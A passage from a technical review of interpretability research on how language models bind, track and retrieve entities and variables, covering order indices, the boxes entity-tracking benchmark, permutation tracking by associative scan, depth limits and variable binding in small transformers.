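The mixture hardly changed when filler made the text ten times as long. With even more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence and the order index became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, the index had almost no effect in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it remained stronger in the second half.

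Many models find information less reliably in the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it may come from a weaker lexical pointer combined with a blurred order index. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment measured how one small model responded to patches and did not test whether these changes cause its errors on long inputs.

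The effect varies with the task and the model. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy for some recent models. Kimi K2.5, for example, solved 40% of school maths problems placed in the middle of an 8,000-token input, but 92% when the problem appeared there twice. By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of harmful requests through long texts and found that their position made little difference to how safely models responded. Neither test isolates how a model retrieves a bound word, so neither settles the hypothesis.

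### Order and word signals inside attention heads

If a pointer contains both an order index and a word, the two should contribute separately to the match between a head's query and the keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) separates these two contributions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of the objects is.

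For each prompt, they formed the matrix *qk*ᵀ from the query *q* at the last token and the key *k* at a box's label. They averaged these matrices separately over boxes whose place in the list matched that of the object in the question and over boxes whose place didn't. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the part of the interaction that depends on order. To isolate the part that depends on the word, they compared prompts in which the object had a different name but the same place.

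The order signal usually occupied two or three dimensions of a head's query-key space, and the word signal occupied nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these parts between two boxes' keys. Swapping either part alone moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

The same method splits an attention score into its sources, because the query is a sum:

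*q* · *k* = *q*ₒᵣ₍ₑᵣ₎ · *k* + *q*ᵥ · *k* + remainder

The first term comes from the order part of the query and the second from the word part. In one example, some of the order signal went to one wrong box and some of the word signal went to another, which would not have been visible in the final attention weights. A sizeable remainder was unexplained. These experiments measured attention, not answers. Lee and colleagues also chose the heads by their attention patterns, and Xu's results show that such patterns are an unreliable guide to what a head contributes.

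Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, chose their heads by causal tests instead. They used texts in which two of three boxes swap contents, and shifted the heads' queries or keys from one pair's tag to another's. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting the query changed which pair received the most attention in 47% of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31%. Shifting both should restore the match, and the rate fell to 12%, compared with 6% for a random shift.

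The other three models did not show this clearly. The effects were weak in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In two Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention in 30% and 36% of cases, but shifting the query had no more effect than a random shift, and shifting both did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. The claim that heads match tags in queries and keys is therefore well supported for one model, while the Llama heads seem to carry the signal mainly in their keys.

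### Models that rely more on words

The mixture differs between models. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, using lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of the models encode position the same way in every layer, by rotating queries and keys. The other nine vary the rotation between layers or leave it out of some layers.

Enouen and Galhotra divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 uniform models and at most 0.53 in the other nine. It ranged from 1.85 in Qwen2.5 72B to 0.28 in the smallest Gemma 4 model. The gap between the two groups is narrow, and it appears only in the average over tasks. The ratio also excludes answers that match none of the three pointers. These made up between 6% and 43% of the total and probably include cases where the order index was slightly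 off.

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found that training on images shifts a model from positional to lexical retrieval.

### Which errors to expect

If the order index is blurred, models should give answers from neighbouring groups, especially in the middle of a list, and the patching experiments found such answers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports a similar spread in Gemma models. When someone in the text removed an object from one box, the models' scores for objects in nearby boxes also fell, although this effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

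A model that relies on position should also have trouble with lists longer than those it trained on. Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model on lists of up to eight objects, and it learned to use position almost exclusively. Its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. Further training on images made its retrieval mainly lexical, and its accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%.

Lexical retrieval should instead confuse groups that contain similar words, however far apart they are. Enouen and Galhotra tested this with three small models that differ in how they encode position. The first applies the rotation in every layer. The second does too, but half of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens. The third has the same limited layers and applies the rotation only in those. Each text contained four keys made of four words, and each key had its own number. The model had to give the number for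 one key. In a separate task, it had to list all the numbers that belonged to a single key.

| Rotation | Positional ratio | One of four keys, no shared words | One of four keys, two shared words | All numbers for one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 0.30 | 97.0% | 84.6% | 35.0% |
| Every layer, half of them limited | 0.40 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 44.0% |
| Limited layers only | 0.14 | 88.2% | 57.4% | 80.8% |

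The most lexical model was the worst at choosing between similar keys and by far the best at collecting everything that matched. Both results are expected from lexical retrieval, but other differences between the models must also matter, because the model in the middle row did worse with similar keys than the one above it despite being no less positional. In a version with longer texts, most of the wrong answers from both the top and bottom models were numbers belonging to another key, so the lexical model made the same kind of error more often.

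Reflexive retrieval depends on an earlier step that finds the answer's token. If that step picks the wrong token, the last token will follow the reference to a wrong answer, which may not be near the right one. A reference that identifies a word could also be ambiguous if the word occurs twice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues never repeated an entity within a list, so their experiments don't test this.

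A model may use an order index to retrieve a bound word and still fail to answer questions about order. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the item at a given position in a list. With 20 items, Qwen3.5 9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the beginning but only 16.1% when counting from the end. Even Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. An index that counts from the beginning could explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the models' vectors.

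## Entity tracking when the state changes

Suppose a text places a clock and a jar in Box 2 and later adds "Remove the jar from Box 2." Matching tags still pair the jar with the box, so a model that only retrieves bound items will wrongly include the jar in its answer. The model also can't erase the jar's original tag, because a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. To track the contents, the model has to record the removal at a later token, and that record has to override the original statement.

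### The boxes benchmark

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the boxes test after finding that an earlier test was too easy. The earlier test, from a 2021 study by Li and colleagues, used texts that described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. A probe identified the state of about 75% of the beakers. But 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state, and for many others an instruction to empty the beaker revealed its state. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases, but on only 3.1% of the cases that required tracking, which made up 12.4% of the total.

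In the boxes test, a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then reports up to 12 operations of three kinds:

- Put the plane into Box 0.
- Remove the car from Box 0.
- Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2.

Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 such texts from a list of 100 objects and asked about every box after every operation. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right objects. They compared the models with a baseline that randomly chooses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

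GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Only one model in the main comparison, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline, and it still answered more than 25% of the questions correctly after seven operations on the same box. When the texts included operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew.

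Early open models also struggled to track boxes whose contents had changed. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Llama 7B correctly identified the contents of 98% of the unchanged boxes but only 4% of the changed ones. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, got 65% of the changed boxes right, partly because it was trained on code.

### How later models score

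*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues) tested two models on a reworded version of the benchmark. The table shows accuracy by the number of operations on the box being asked about, with two worked examples included in the prompt.

| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 16% | 12% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 9% | 7% |
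| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 69% | 67% | 57% |

The scores depend heavily on the prompt. With no examples or instructions, Llama's accuracy after one operation was only 29%.

Newer models can still lose track quickly if they have to answer at once. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave Gemma-4-26b short histories in which named objects swap locations. With four objects, it placed them correctly this often:

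| Number of swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object that the last swap moved | 100% | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| An object that no swap moved | 100% | 98% | 31% | 17% |

The model could always report the last swap, and it answered at least 88% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the current locations. So it could retrieve information from the text and interpret the questions, but it failed to compute the combined effect of the swaps. It even gave wrong locations for objects that had never moved.

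Models do much better on short stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron generated stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and asked where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B almost always answered correctly, regardless of the number of objects and places. Human participants averaged 75% on open questions and 79% on multiple-choice questions.

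This comparison favours the models, because the participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, whereas a model can attend to the whole story while answering. It is probably also easier to work out where an object ends up than what a box contains, since the last sentence that moves the object often gives the answer.

### Three possible strategies

One of the texts that Tang and colleagues use starts with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1 and a clock and a jar in Box 2, along with objects in the other four boxes. Three operations then add a watch to Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A model could find this answer in several ways:

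- It could update a record of all the boxes while reading, and look up Box 1 at the end.
- It could wait for the question and then apply the operations on Box 1 in order, one after another, as the last token's vector passes through the layers.
- It could wait for the question and then gather everything relevant to Box 1 at once.

Tang and colleagues tested these strategies with probes on the vector at the last token. For each of the 100 objects, one probe predicted which box the object was in, if any, and another predicted only whether it was in the queried box. They scored the probes on objects mentioned in the text, since unmentioned objects are easy to classify as being in no box.

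In CodeLlama-13B, probe accuracy for the whole state stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. For the box in the question, it reached almost 0.9. That figure overstates how well the probes did, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and a probe can score well by usually answering "no". The probes detected 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they assigned to it were there. The difference between this box and the others is still large, and Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar difference.

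The model could still be updating a record as it reads, storing each box's contents where the text last mentions that box. To test this, Tang and colleagues also trained probes on activations at the box numbers within the operations. In CodeLlama, these probes detected only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they assigned to the box were there. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. This is evidence against a running record, though a linear probe could miss one stored in another form.

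If the model applied the operations one after another across layers, its last vector should first represent Box 1 with the peach, then with the peach and the watch, and finally with all three objects. Probes for the older contents should then work best in earlier layers. Instead, they worked best in about the same layers as the probes for the final contents, and they were less accurate. One would expect this if the model gathers everything at once, since the older contents partly overlap with the final ones.

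### How a model adds an object

"Put the watch into Box 1" gives the model much the same information as "The watch is in Box 1", and CodeLlama-13B processes the two sentences in similar ways. Tang and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit for each. Both circuits have the four groups of attention heads known from the circuit for boxes whose contents don't change.

The circuits share many of the heads that act at the last token, but few of the heads that read the original sentence. The reading heads still do a similar job, since one circuit still worked well when Tang and colleagues replaced its reading heads with those from the other. Directions selected to transfer the position of one kind of object also worked just as well for the other kind, which shows that the position signal uses the same directions in both cases.

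The circuits explain only the first object that the model names. When the text added one new object to a box, CodeLlama's first word was right 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only about 19%. It usually listed either the original contents or the new object, but not both.

### How a model removes an object

To study removal, Tang and colleagues compared an object's score as the next word with and without a sentence that removes the object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object's score rose least, so the object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question didn't ask about.

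Tang and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether the text had placed an object in a box, removed it or done neither. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read this information at both "jar" and "2". The researchers erased it from one token at a time to find out which copy the model uses. Erasing it at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at "2" did not.

The model therefore relies on a removal tag at the object, and this tag suppresses the object in answers about any box. This shortcut works on the benchmark because each object exists only once, so an object removed from its box is not in any other box. Moving an object works like a removal plus an addition, with a removal tag at the object and a signal at the number of its new box.

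A signal at the box number would be more precise, but it became harder to read as the number of operations increased, while the signal at the object stayed fairly stable. That may be why the model relies on the less precise signal. Tang and colleagues looked for the heads that read the removal tag but didn't find them, so the account of removing objects is less complete than the one for adding them.

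### Three failures that the removal tag predicts

If removal works through a tag that ignores the box, models should fail on certain texts that the benchmark doesn't include. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts of each of these kinds:

- Impossible removal: the hat is in Box 3, but the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0." The hat should still be in Box 3.
- Duplicate object: there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The other should still be in Box 3.
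- Returned object: the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, where it should now be.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of these failures Tang and colleagues repaired by erasing the removal tag at the object in whichever single layer worked best.

| Kind of text | CodeLlama-13B failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B failures | Repaired |
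|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Duplicate object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Returned object | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Duplicate objects provide the clearest evidence because the right answer is clear from the text. An impossible removal is more ambiguous, because a reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong.

Llama almost never failed on returned objects, so it must somehow let the later operation override the tag. Its 50% repair rate for these texts is based on only a handful of failures. CodeLlama often failed on them, and erasing the tag helped much less than in the other cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to take the order of the two operations into account, and erasing a tag can't help with that.

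### Exchanging the contents of two boxes

A swap is harder than an addition or a removal because the text doesn't name the objects being moved. Oh and Demberg studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then the contents of R and S are swapped. A model could update its representation of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. Or it could keep the original pairs and, when asked about R, look up what the text originally placed in S.

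Patching experiments supported the second possibility. Information about the sock went directly from the original statement to the answer, without passing through the boxes named in the swap sentence. Replacing the vector at the end of the swap sentence also affected the answers less than replacing the one at the end of the prompt.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved. Some carry information about the swap, some use it to redirect the reference from R to S, and others follow that reference to the sock. The table compares the whole model with the circuit alone and with random sets of the same number of heads. The measure covers only the three objects in the text.

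| Model | Heads in the circuit | Whole model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that models do most of the computation when they reach the question. They don't confirm the account of removal, because Oh and Demberg tested only swaps. Their main experiments used a single swap, which requires only one redirection.

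Several swaps can require a chain of redirections. Suppose the toy starts in T, S and T swap contents, and then R and S do. Tracing R's contents backward leads to S through the later swap and then to T through the earlier one, so R contains the toy. The model can't look up both steps independently, because the later swap determines which box to look for in the earlier one.

### Evidence for a state carried forward

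Dai and Fan found signs that a model does carry some of the state forward while reading. They gave Gemma-4-26b pairs of histories, each with two swaps. The histories in a pair differed in the first swap but described the second in the same sentence. At layer 8 and above, they copied the vectors at that sentence from one history into the other. If those vectors described only the second swap, copying them should have changed nothing.

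Instead, the model's answers shifted towards the locations in the other history. For objects whose locations differed, it gave the other history's location in 28% to 59% of cases, depending on the set-up, compared with 13% to 39% when Dai and Fan put the model's own vectors back as a control. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time, so the copied vectors hadn't simply overwritten its record of that sentence.

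The effect was sometimes small. With four objects and a first swap that changed nothing in the other history, the rates were 47% and 39%. The result also comes from one model and very short histories, but it counts against the view that models never update anything before the question. Swaps may encourage updating more than the benchmark's operations do. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can avoid updating in the boxes test because its operations name the objects they affect.

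### Combining swaps in a few rounds

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to combine rearrangements (permutations) of three or five objects. Each input was a sequence of 100 permutations, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each one.

The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. Take four objects in the order ABCD and four swaps:

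1. Swap the objects in places 1 and 2.
2. Swap the objects in places 2 and 3.
3. Swap the objects in places 3 and 4.
4. Swap the objects in places 1 and 2.

The order changes in four steps, from ABCD to BACD, BCAD, BCDA and finally CBDA. Each step can start only after the one before it is finished.

An associative scan is faster because it combines neighbouring swaps before applying them to the objects. In the table, *wxyz* stands for any starting order.

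| Round | Swaps combined | *wxyz* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | *xywz* |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | *xwzy* |
| 2 | All four | *yxzw* |

The two combinations in the first round don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them at the same time. The second round applies the rule for swaps 3 and 4 to the result of the rule for swaps 1 and 2. Applying the final rule to ABCD gives CBDA, as before. The method works because rearrangements are associative, which means the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same.

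Each round doubles the number of swaps that one result covers, so *n* swaps take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. For example, 100 swaps take seven rounds instead of 100 steps. A transformer can perform one round per layer, using attention to combine results from different parts of the sequence. Until the last round, most of these results describe the effect of a stretch of swaps, not the order of the objects at any moment.

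Li and colleagues found the pattern expected if the model uses a scan. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then, at each layer, restored the original vectors for longer and longer parts of the sequence. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer parts to recover the original answer, because information about the first rearrangement had already moved further along. Probes could also decode the correct order for exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers.

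Some models used a shortcut based on parity for part of the answer and the scan for the rest. Every rearrangement, and every sequence of rearrangements, is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. A model can work out a sequence's parity by counting the odd rearrangements, regardless of their order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible answers, or 60 of the 120 orders of five objects. In these models, probes could decode the parity from early layers, and some heads attended mainly to odd rearrangements.

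The models that used only the scan generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity shortcut.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't prove that a model runs exactly these algorithms, but they found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time.

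The contrast with Tang and colleagues' results probably has two causes. Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state after every step, which ordinary text rarely requires. The tasks also differ in how much the operations depend on each other. If every operation names its objects, the model can find the watch from the last operation that mentions it and ignore all earlier ones, whereas with permutations every step can affect the final state.

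The boxes test becomes more like permutation tracking when operations don't name the objects they move. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a version with 32 operations in which every move has the form "Move the contents of Box H to Box F". Half of the boxes are empty, so each object moves more often.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it produces the next token. Complexity theory makes this limit precise: with limited numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.

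Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a permutation problem of this kind. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through sequences of every length. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can do it with a scan.

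Three objects are easier to track because their rearrangements correspond to the turns and flips of a triangle, and counting these in a suitable way gives the final order in a fixed number of layers. But Li and colleagues found no model that used such a method, even when trained on three objects, so what a transformer can compute in theory is a poor guide to what it learns.

The limit applies to sequences of unbounded length and implies little about short ones. A scan can combine a million rearrangements in only 20 rounds, so the limit can't explain why Gemma-4-26b, which has 30 layers, makes mistakes after three swaps. The model evidently hasn't learned a reliable way to combine swaps.

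### Writing down intermediate states

Chain of thought relaxes the depth limit. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, and the next token passes through all the layers again. If the model writes down the order of the objects after every swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to an order it can read. The number of sequential steps the model can perform then grows with the length of the written reasoning.

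Dai and Fan compared 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, 12 of them could track more swaps, and the number rose by a median factor of 4.6 across all 13. In Gemma-4-26b, reasoning also corrected 38 of the 39 wrong locations that the copied vectors had produced. The model's written reasoning restated the initial locations and applied both swaps in order, so the model no longer depended on the state in the altered vectors.

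Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps also help by dividing the text into shorter stretches, so the model's tags have less time to fade.

Errors can still accumulate in a long chain of thought. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the probability of an error at step *d* grows as the chain gets longer:

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ describes how quickly attention to earlier states deteriorates, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention remains usable. The probability of completing *m* steps without an error is then at most

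exp(−*m*ε₀ − γ*m*(*m* + 1)/2*L*)

If the error rate were constant, only the first term in the exponent would remain.

In permutation puzzles, a model has to find the moves that lead from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves. If its error rate per move were constant, it would have solved about 47% of those that needed 30 moves and 29% of those that needed 50. It actually solved 34% and less than 10%.

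This fits a growing error rate, but longer puzzles also require a harder search for the right moves, so the decline in accuracy doesn't measure tracking alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention spreading away from the relevant tokens, but they estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth. Across 12 models, accuracy on the puzzles was 17% to 42% with chain of thought alone and 76% to 94% when the models could use external tools for the computation.

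Written steps also help only if the model can connect them to the right place in the text. Dai and Fan asked models to count identical items in a row, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. Across 205 models, the median length up to which a model usually counted correctly was 50 items, and the highest was 627. In the 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, the median change from turning it on was zero. A model tracking swaps can find its place again after writing down the current state because each swap specifies the locations it affects, but a model that has written that it counted 40 identical items has no way to recognise the forty-first.

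## Variables and abstract roles

A variable makes a binding general, because an operation such as "double *x*" applies in the same way to every value of *x*. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus treats this generality as essential. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. If it has learned to return *x* for any *x*, it will copy 0111 correctly. If it has learned each digit separately, it may answer 0110, because none of its examples had a 1 in the last place.

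### Three tests for a variable

Marcus's criterion leads to three tests:

- New values: the operation should work for a value that the model has never met in that role.
- Reassignment: after *x = 3* and then *x = 5*, operations on *x* should use 5.
- References: after *x = 3* and *y = x*, operations on *y* should give the same result as if the text had set *y* to 3 directly.

A binding ID seems to work with new values, since Feng and Steinhardt could swap one country for another without disturbing the pairing. But all those countries appeared many times in the model's training data, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a word that had never appeared in that role.

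Tagging each value with its variable is not enough to handle reassignment. If a text contains *a = 3* and later *a = 5*, both numbers match *a*, so the model also has to represent which assignment is the latest. CodeLlama-13B often failed at the similar task of tracking an object that left one box and later went into another, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed.

When one variable refers to another, a tag gives only one link. In *b = a*, it pairs *b* with the word "a", so the model has to search again to find the number. A chain of references takes several redirections of the kind that Oh and Demberg found for swapped boxes.

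### Learning to follow references

With a pretrained language model, researchers rarely know which values it has seen in which roles. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on short programs and nothing else. A shortened example is

*k = 3, m = k, b = 8, q = b, z = q, #z:*

where the last item asks for the value of *z*. The model has to go from *z* to *q*, from *q* to *b* and from *b* to 8, while ignoring the chain that leads from *m* to 3.

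The full programs have 16 assignments, with letters as variables and single digits as values. The answer is one to four steps away, with each distance equally common. In early experiments with simpler programs, the model could find the answer without following references, for example by choosing the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long distractor chains common, including chains that branch off from the correct one.

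The model has 12 layers with eight heads each. It learned from 450,000 programs and went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Give the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follow the references |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because the first line always assigns a number and long chains tend to start near the top. It was correct on over 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

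### One program, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues investigated how the trained model gets from *z* to 8 by patching in individual vectors from a second program that differed only in the number at the end of the chain, such as *b = 5* instead of *b = 8*. They then checked whether the model answered 5.

For programs like the example, in which the answer comes after the first two lines, the value travels like this:

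1. In layers 6 and 7, heads bring the 8 to the "b" in *q = b*.
2. In layers 7 to 9, heads bring it to the "q" in *z = q*, and from there to the "z" in the query.
3. In layer 11, three heads move it to the final colon, where the model gives its answer.

One head in layer 8 takes part in two different steps of the chain. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents different links in a similar way, which it would need to do to apply one operation repeatedly.

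The vector at the end of an assignment contains both the value and the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found ten directions in this 512-dimensional vector that encode the digit and 26 that encode the name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This resembles a lookback, with the name in *b = 8* as the address, the digit as the payload, and the "b" in *q = b* supplying the pointer.

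The model must move values along all the chains, including the distractors, because the query that identifies the relevant chain comes last. In the boxes benchmark, by contrast, models did most of the processing after the question.

The variables' values apparently stay spread across the program. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at the end of a line, but even at the best layer, the probes were right for only 31% of the variables that had a value.

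The trace is incomplete for four-step chains. The model solves them, but patching changed its answer only at the number itself and at the next link. The value may reach the end by several routes at once, in which case replacing one vector would not change the answer.

### The shortcut that remained

The model kept part of its early shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, the first layer still sends the number directly to the final colon. Replacing the vector there changed the answer over 80% of the time throughout training. The shortcut for line 2 disappeared once the model had learned to follow references.

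This matters when programs differ from those in training. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It did well at every length if the answer came after line 1, but if the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

The mechanism for following references works beyond the training examples. Wu and colleagues trained a new model with 10% of the combinations of variable and number withheld, and it learned just as well and handled the withheld combinations too. The original model had seen chains of at most four steps in training, but it could follow chains of up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't on the first two lines.

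The 13-step result is surprising because the model has only 12 layers and makes its first step in layer 6. The model may combine neighbouring links before it has the value, much as an associative scan combines swaps, but Wu and colleagues didn't trace its computation on these programs. The test may also have been easier than it sounds, because a 13-step chain in a program with 16 assignments leaves only three other lines, and so few wrong numbers to choose from.

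The model passes the test of references, except where the shortcut interferes. It passes a mild version of the test of new values, since each digit had appeared in training with other variables. Wu and colleagues don't discuss reassignment.

### One circuit for adding numbers and variables

Their model only has to report a value, while Marcus's criterion concerns operations on values. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined variables with arithmetic. A typical problem is

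*c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 =*

and the answer is 36. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again, so *a* + 19 would be 2.

Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of all number pairs out of training in every form, so if they left out 1 + 3, the model also never saw *c* + 3 with *c = 1*. Some variables never appeared as the first term in a sum, and others never appeared as the second. The trained model solved 99.4% of the problems with withheld number pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in withheld positions.

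The model is small enough to explain almost completely. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a feed-forward layer:

1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number takes in the name of its variable, so the vector at 17 now contains *f*. The equals sign takes in the two terms of the sum, *f* and 19.
2. In the second attention layer, the equals sign uses the name *f* to find the 17 and retrieves it, along with the 19.
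3. The feed-forward layer adds the two numbers.

The second step is lexical retrieval. If the sum contains only numbers, the equals sign retrieves the numbers, and the last step is the same.

To check that the addition is the same, Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors that enter the feed-forward layer. For two problems with the same underlying sum, one with variables and one with plain numbers, the vectors were nearly identical. They also skipped the search for the numbers and gave the feed-forward layer each pair directly, in the form attention would have delivered. The layer added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. So the model has one operation for addition and applies it to whatever numbers it receives, which comes close to what Marcus asks for.

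The model learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps. The lookup for variables appeared later, between about steps 5,300 and 5,400. Exoo and colleagues partly explain this order. They proved that, in a simplified model that can already add, training on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the match between the variable's name in the sum and the same name at its assigned number.

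But at first the lookup worked better for some variables than for others. Until about step 14,500, the model failed on sums with the variable *b* in a position where it never appeared in training, because attention from the equals sign to *b* was too weak there. By step 16,000 the problem had disappeared, though the model had still seen no such examples. In another run, the problem occurred with a different variable.

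### Variables in pretrained code models

Evidence for a subspace of variables is weaker in large pretrained models. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) generated 1,000 random programs with 26 variables and recorded a Qwen2.5 model's vectors wherever a program refers to a variable. They trained a probe to identify the variable and kept the 30 dimensions that helped it most. On a two-dimensional map of these dimensions, the occurrences of each variable form a separate cluster, regardless of the surrounding code.

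They interpret this as a subspace for binding variables. However, the vector at the token "v" contains the letter *v* from the start, and they chose the 30 dimensions because those distinguish the letters, so the clusters could appear even if the model never used them to find a value. Swapping these dimensions between programs, as Wu and colleagues did in their small model, would test the interpretation better.

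Zhao and Du also hid a variable's name in real code and had models restore it. They removed the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable's later uses to its definition. On Python code, this lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 0.890 to 0.853, while removing eight random heads lowered it to 0.882. The selected heads therefore help resolve references, but the model can do most of the task without them. In Llama-3.1-8B the contrast was less clear, because removing random heads lowered the score more than half as much as removing the selected ones.

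A model may recognise a variable without representing its role in the program, such as accumulating a total or storing the best candidate so far. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) provides a dataset for studying this, with labels for eleven such roles in 126,926 files of real code.

### Words that fill abstract roles

A pattern can involve variables even if the text never names them. In each of "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the first and third words are the same. We can write the pattern as ABA, where A and B stand for any two words. Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

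In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and asked them to complete a third. The patterns were made of random tokens, so the models could not rely on familiar word combinations. Llama-3.1-70B got 95% right.

For example, take a prompt with the lines "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", where the last word of the third line is missing. Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer, "ks", in three stages:

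1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into roles. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the words match. It retrieves that word's place in the example and not the word itself. "Same as the first word" amounts to the role A.
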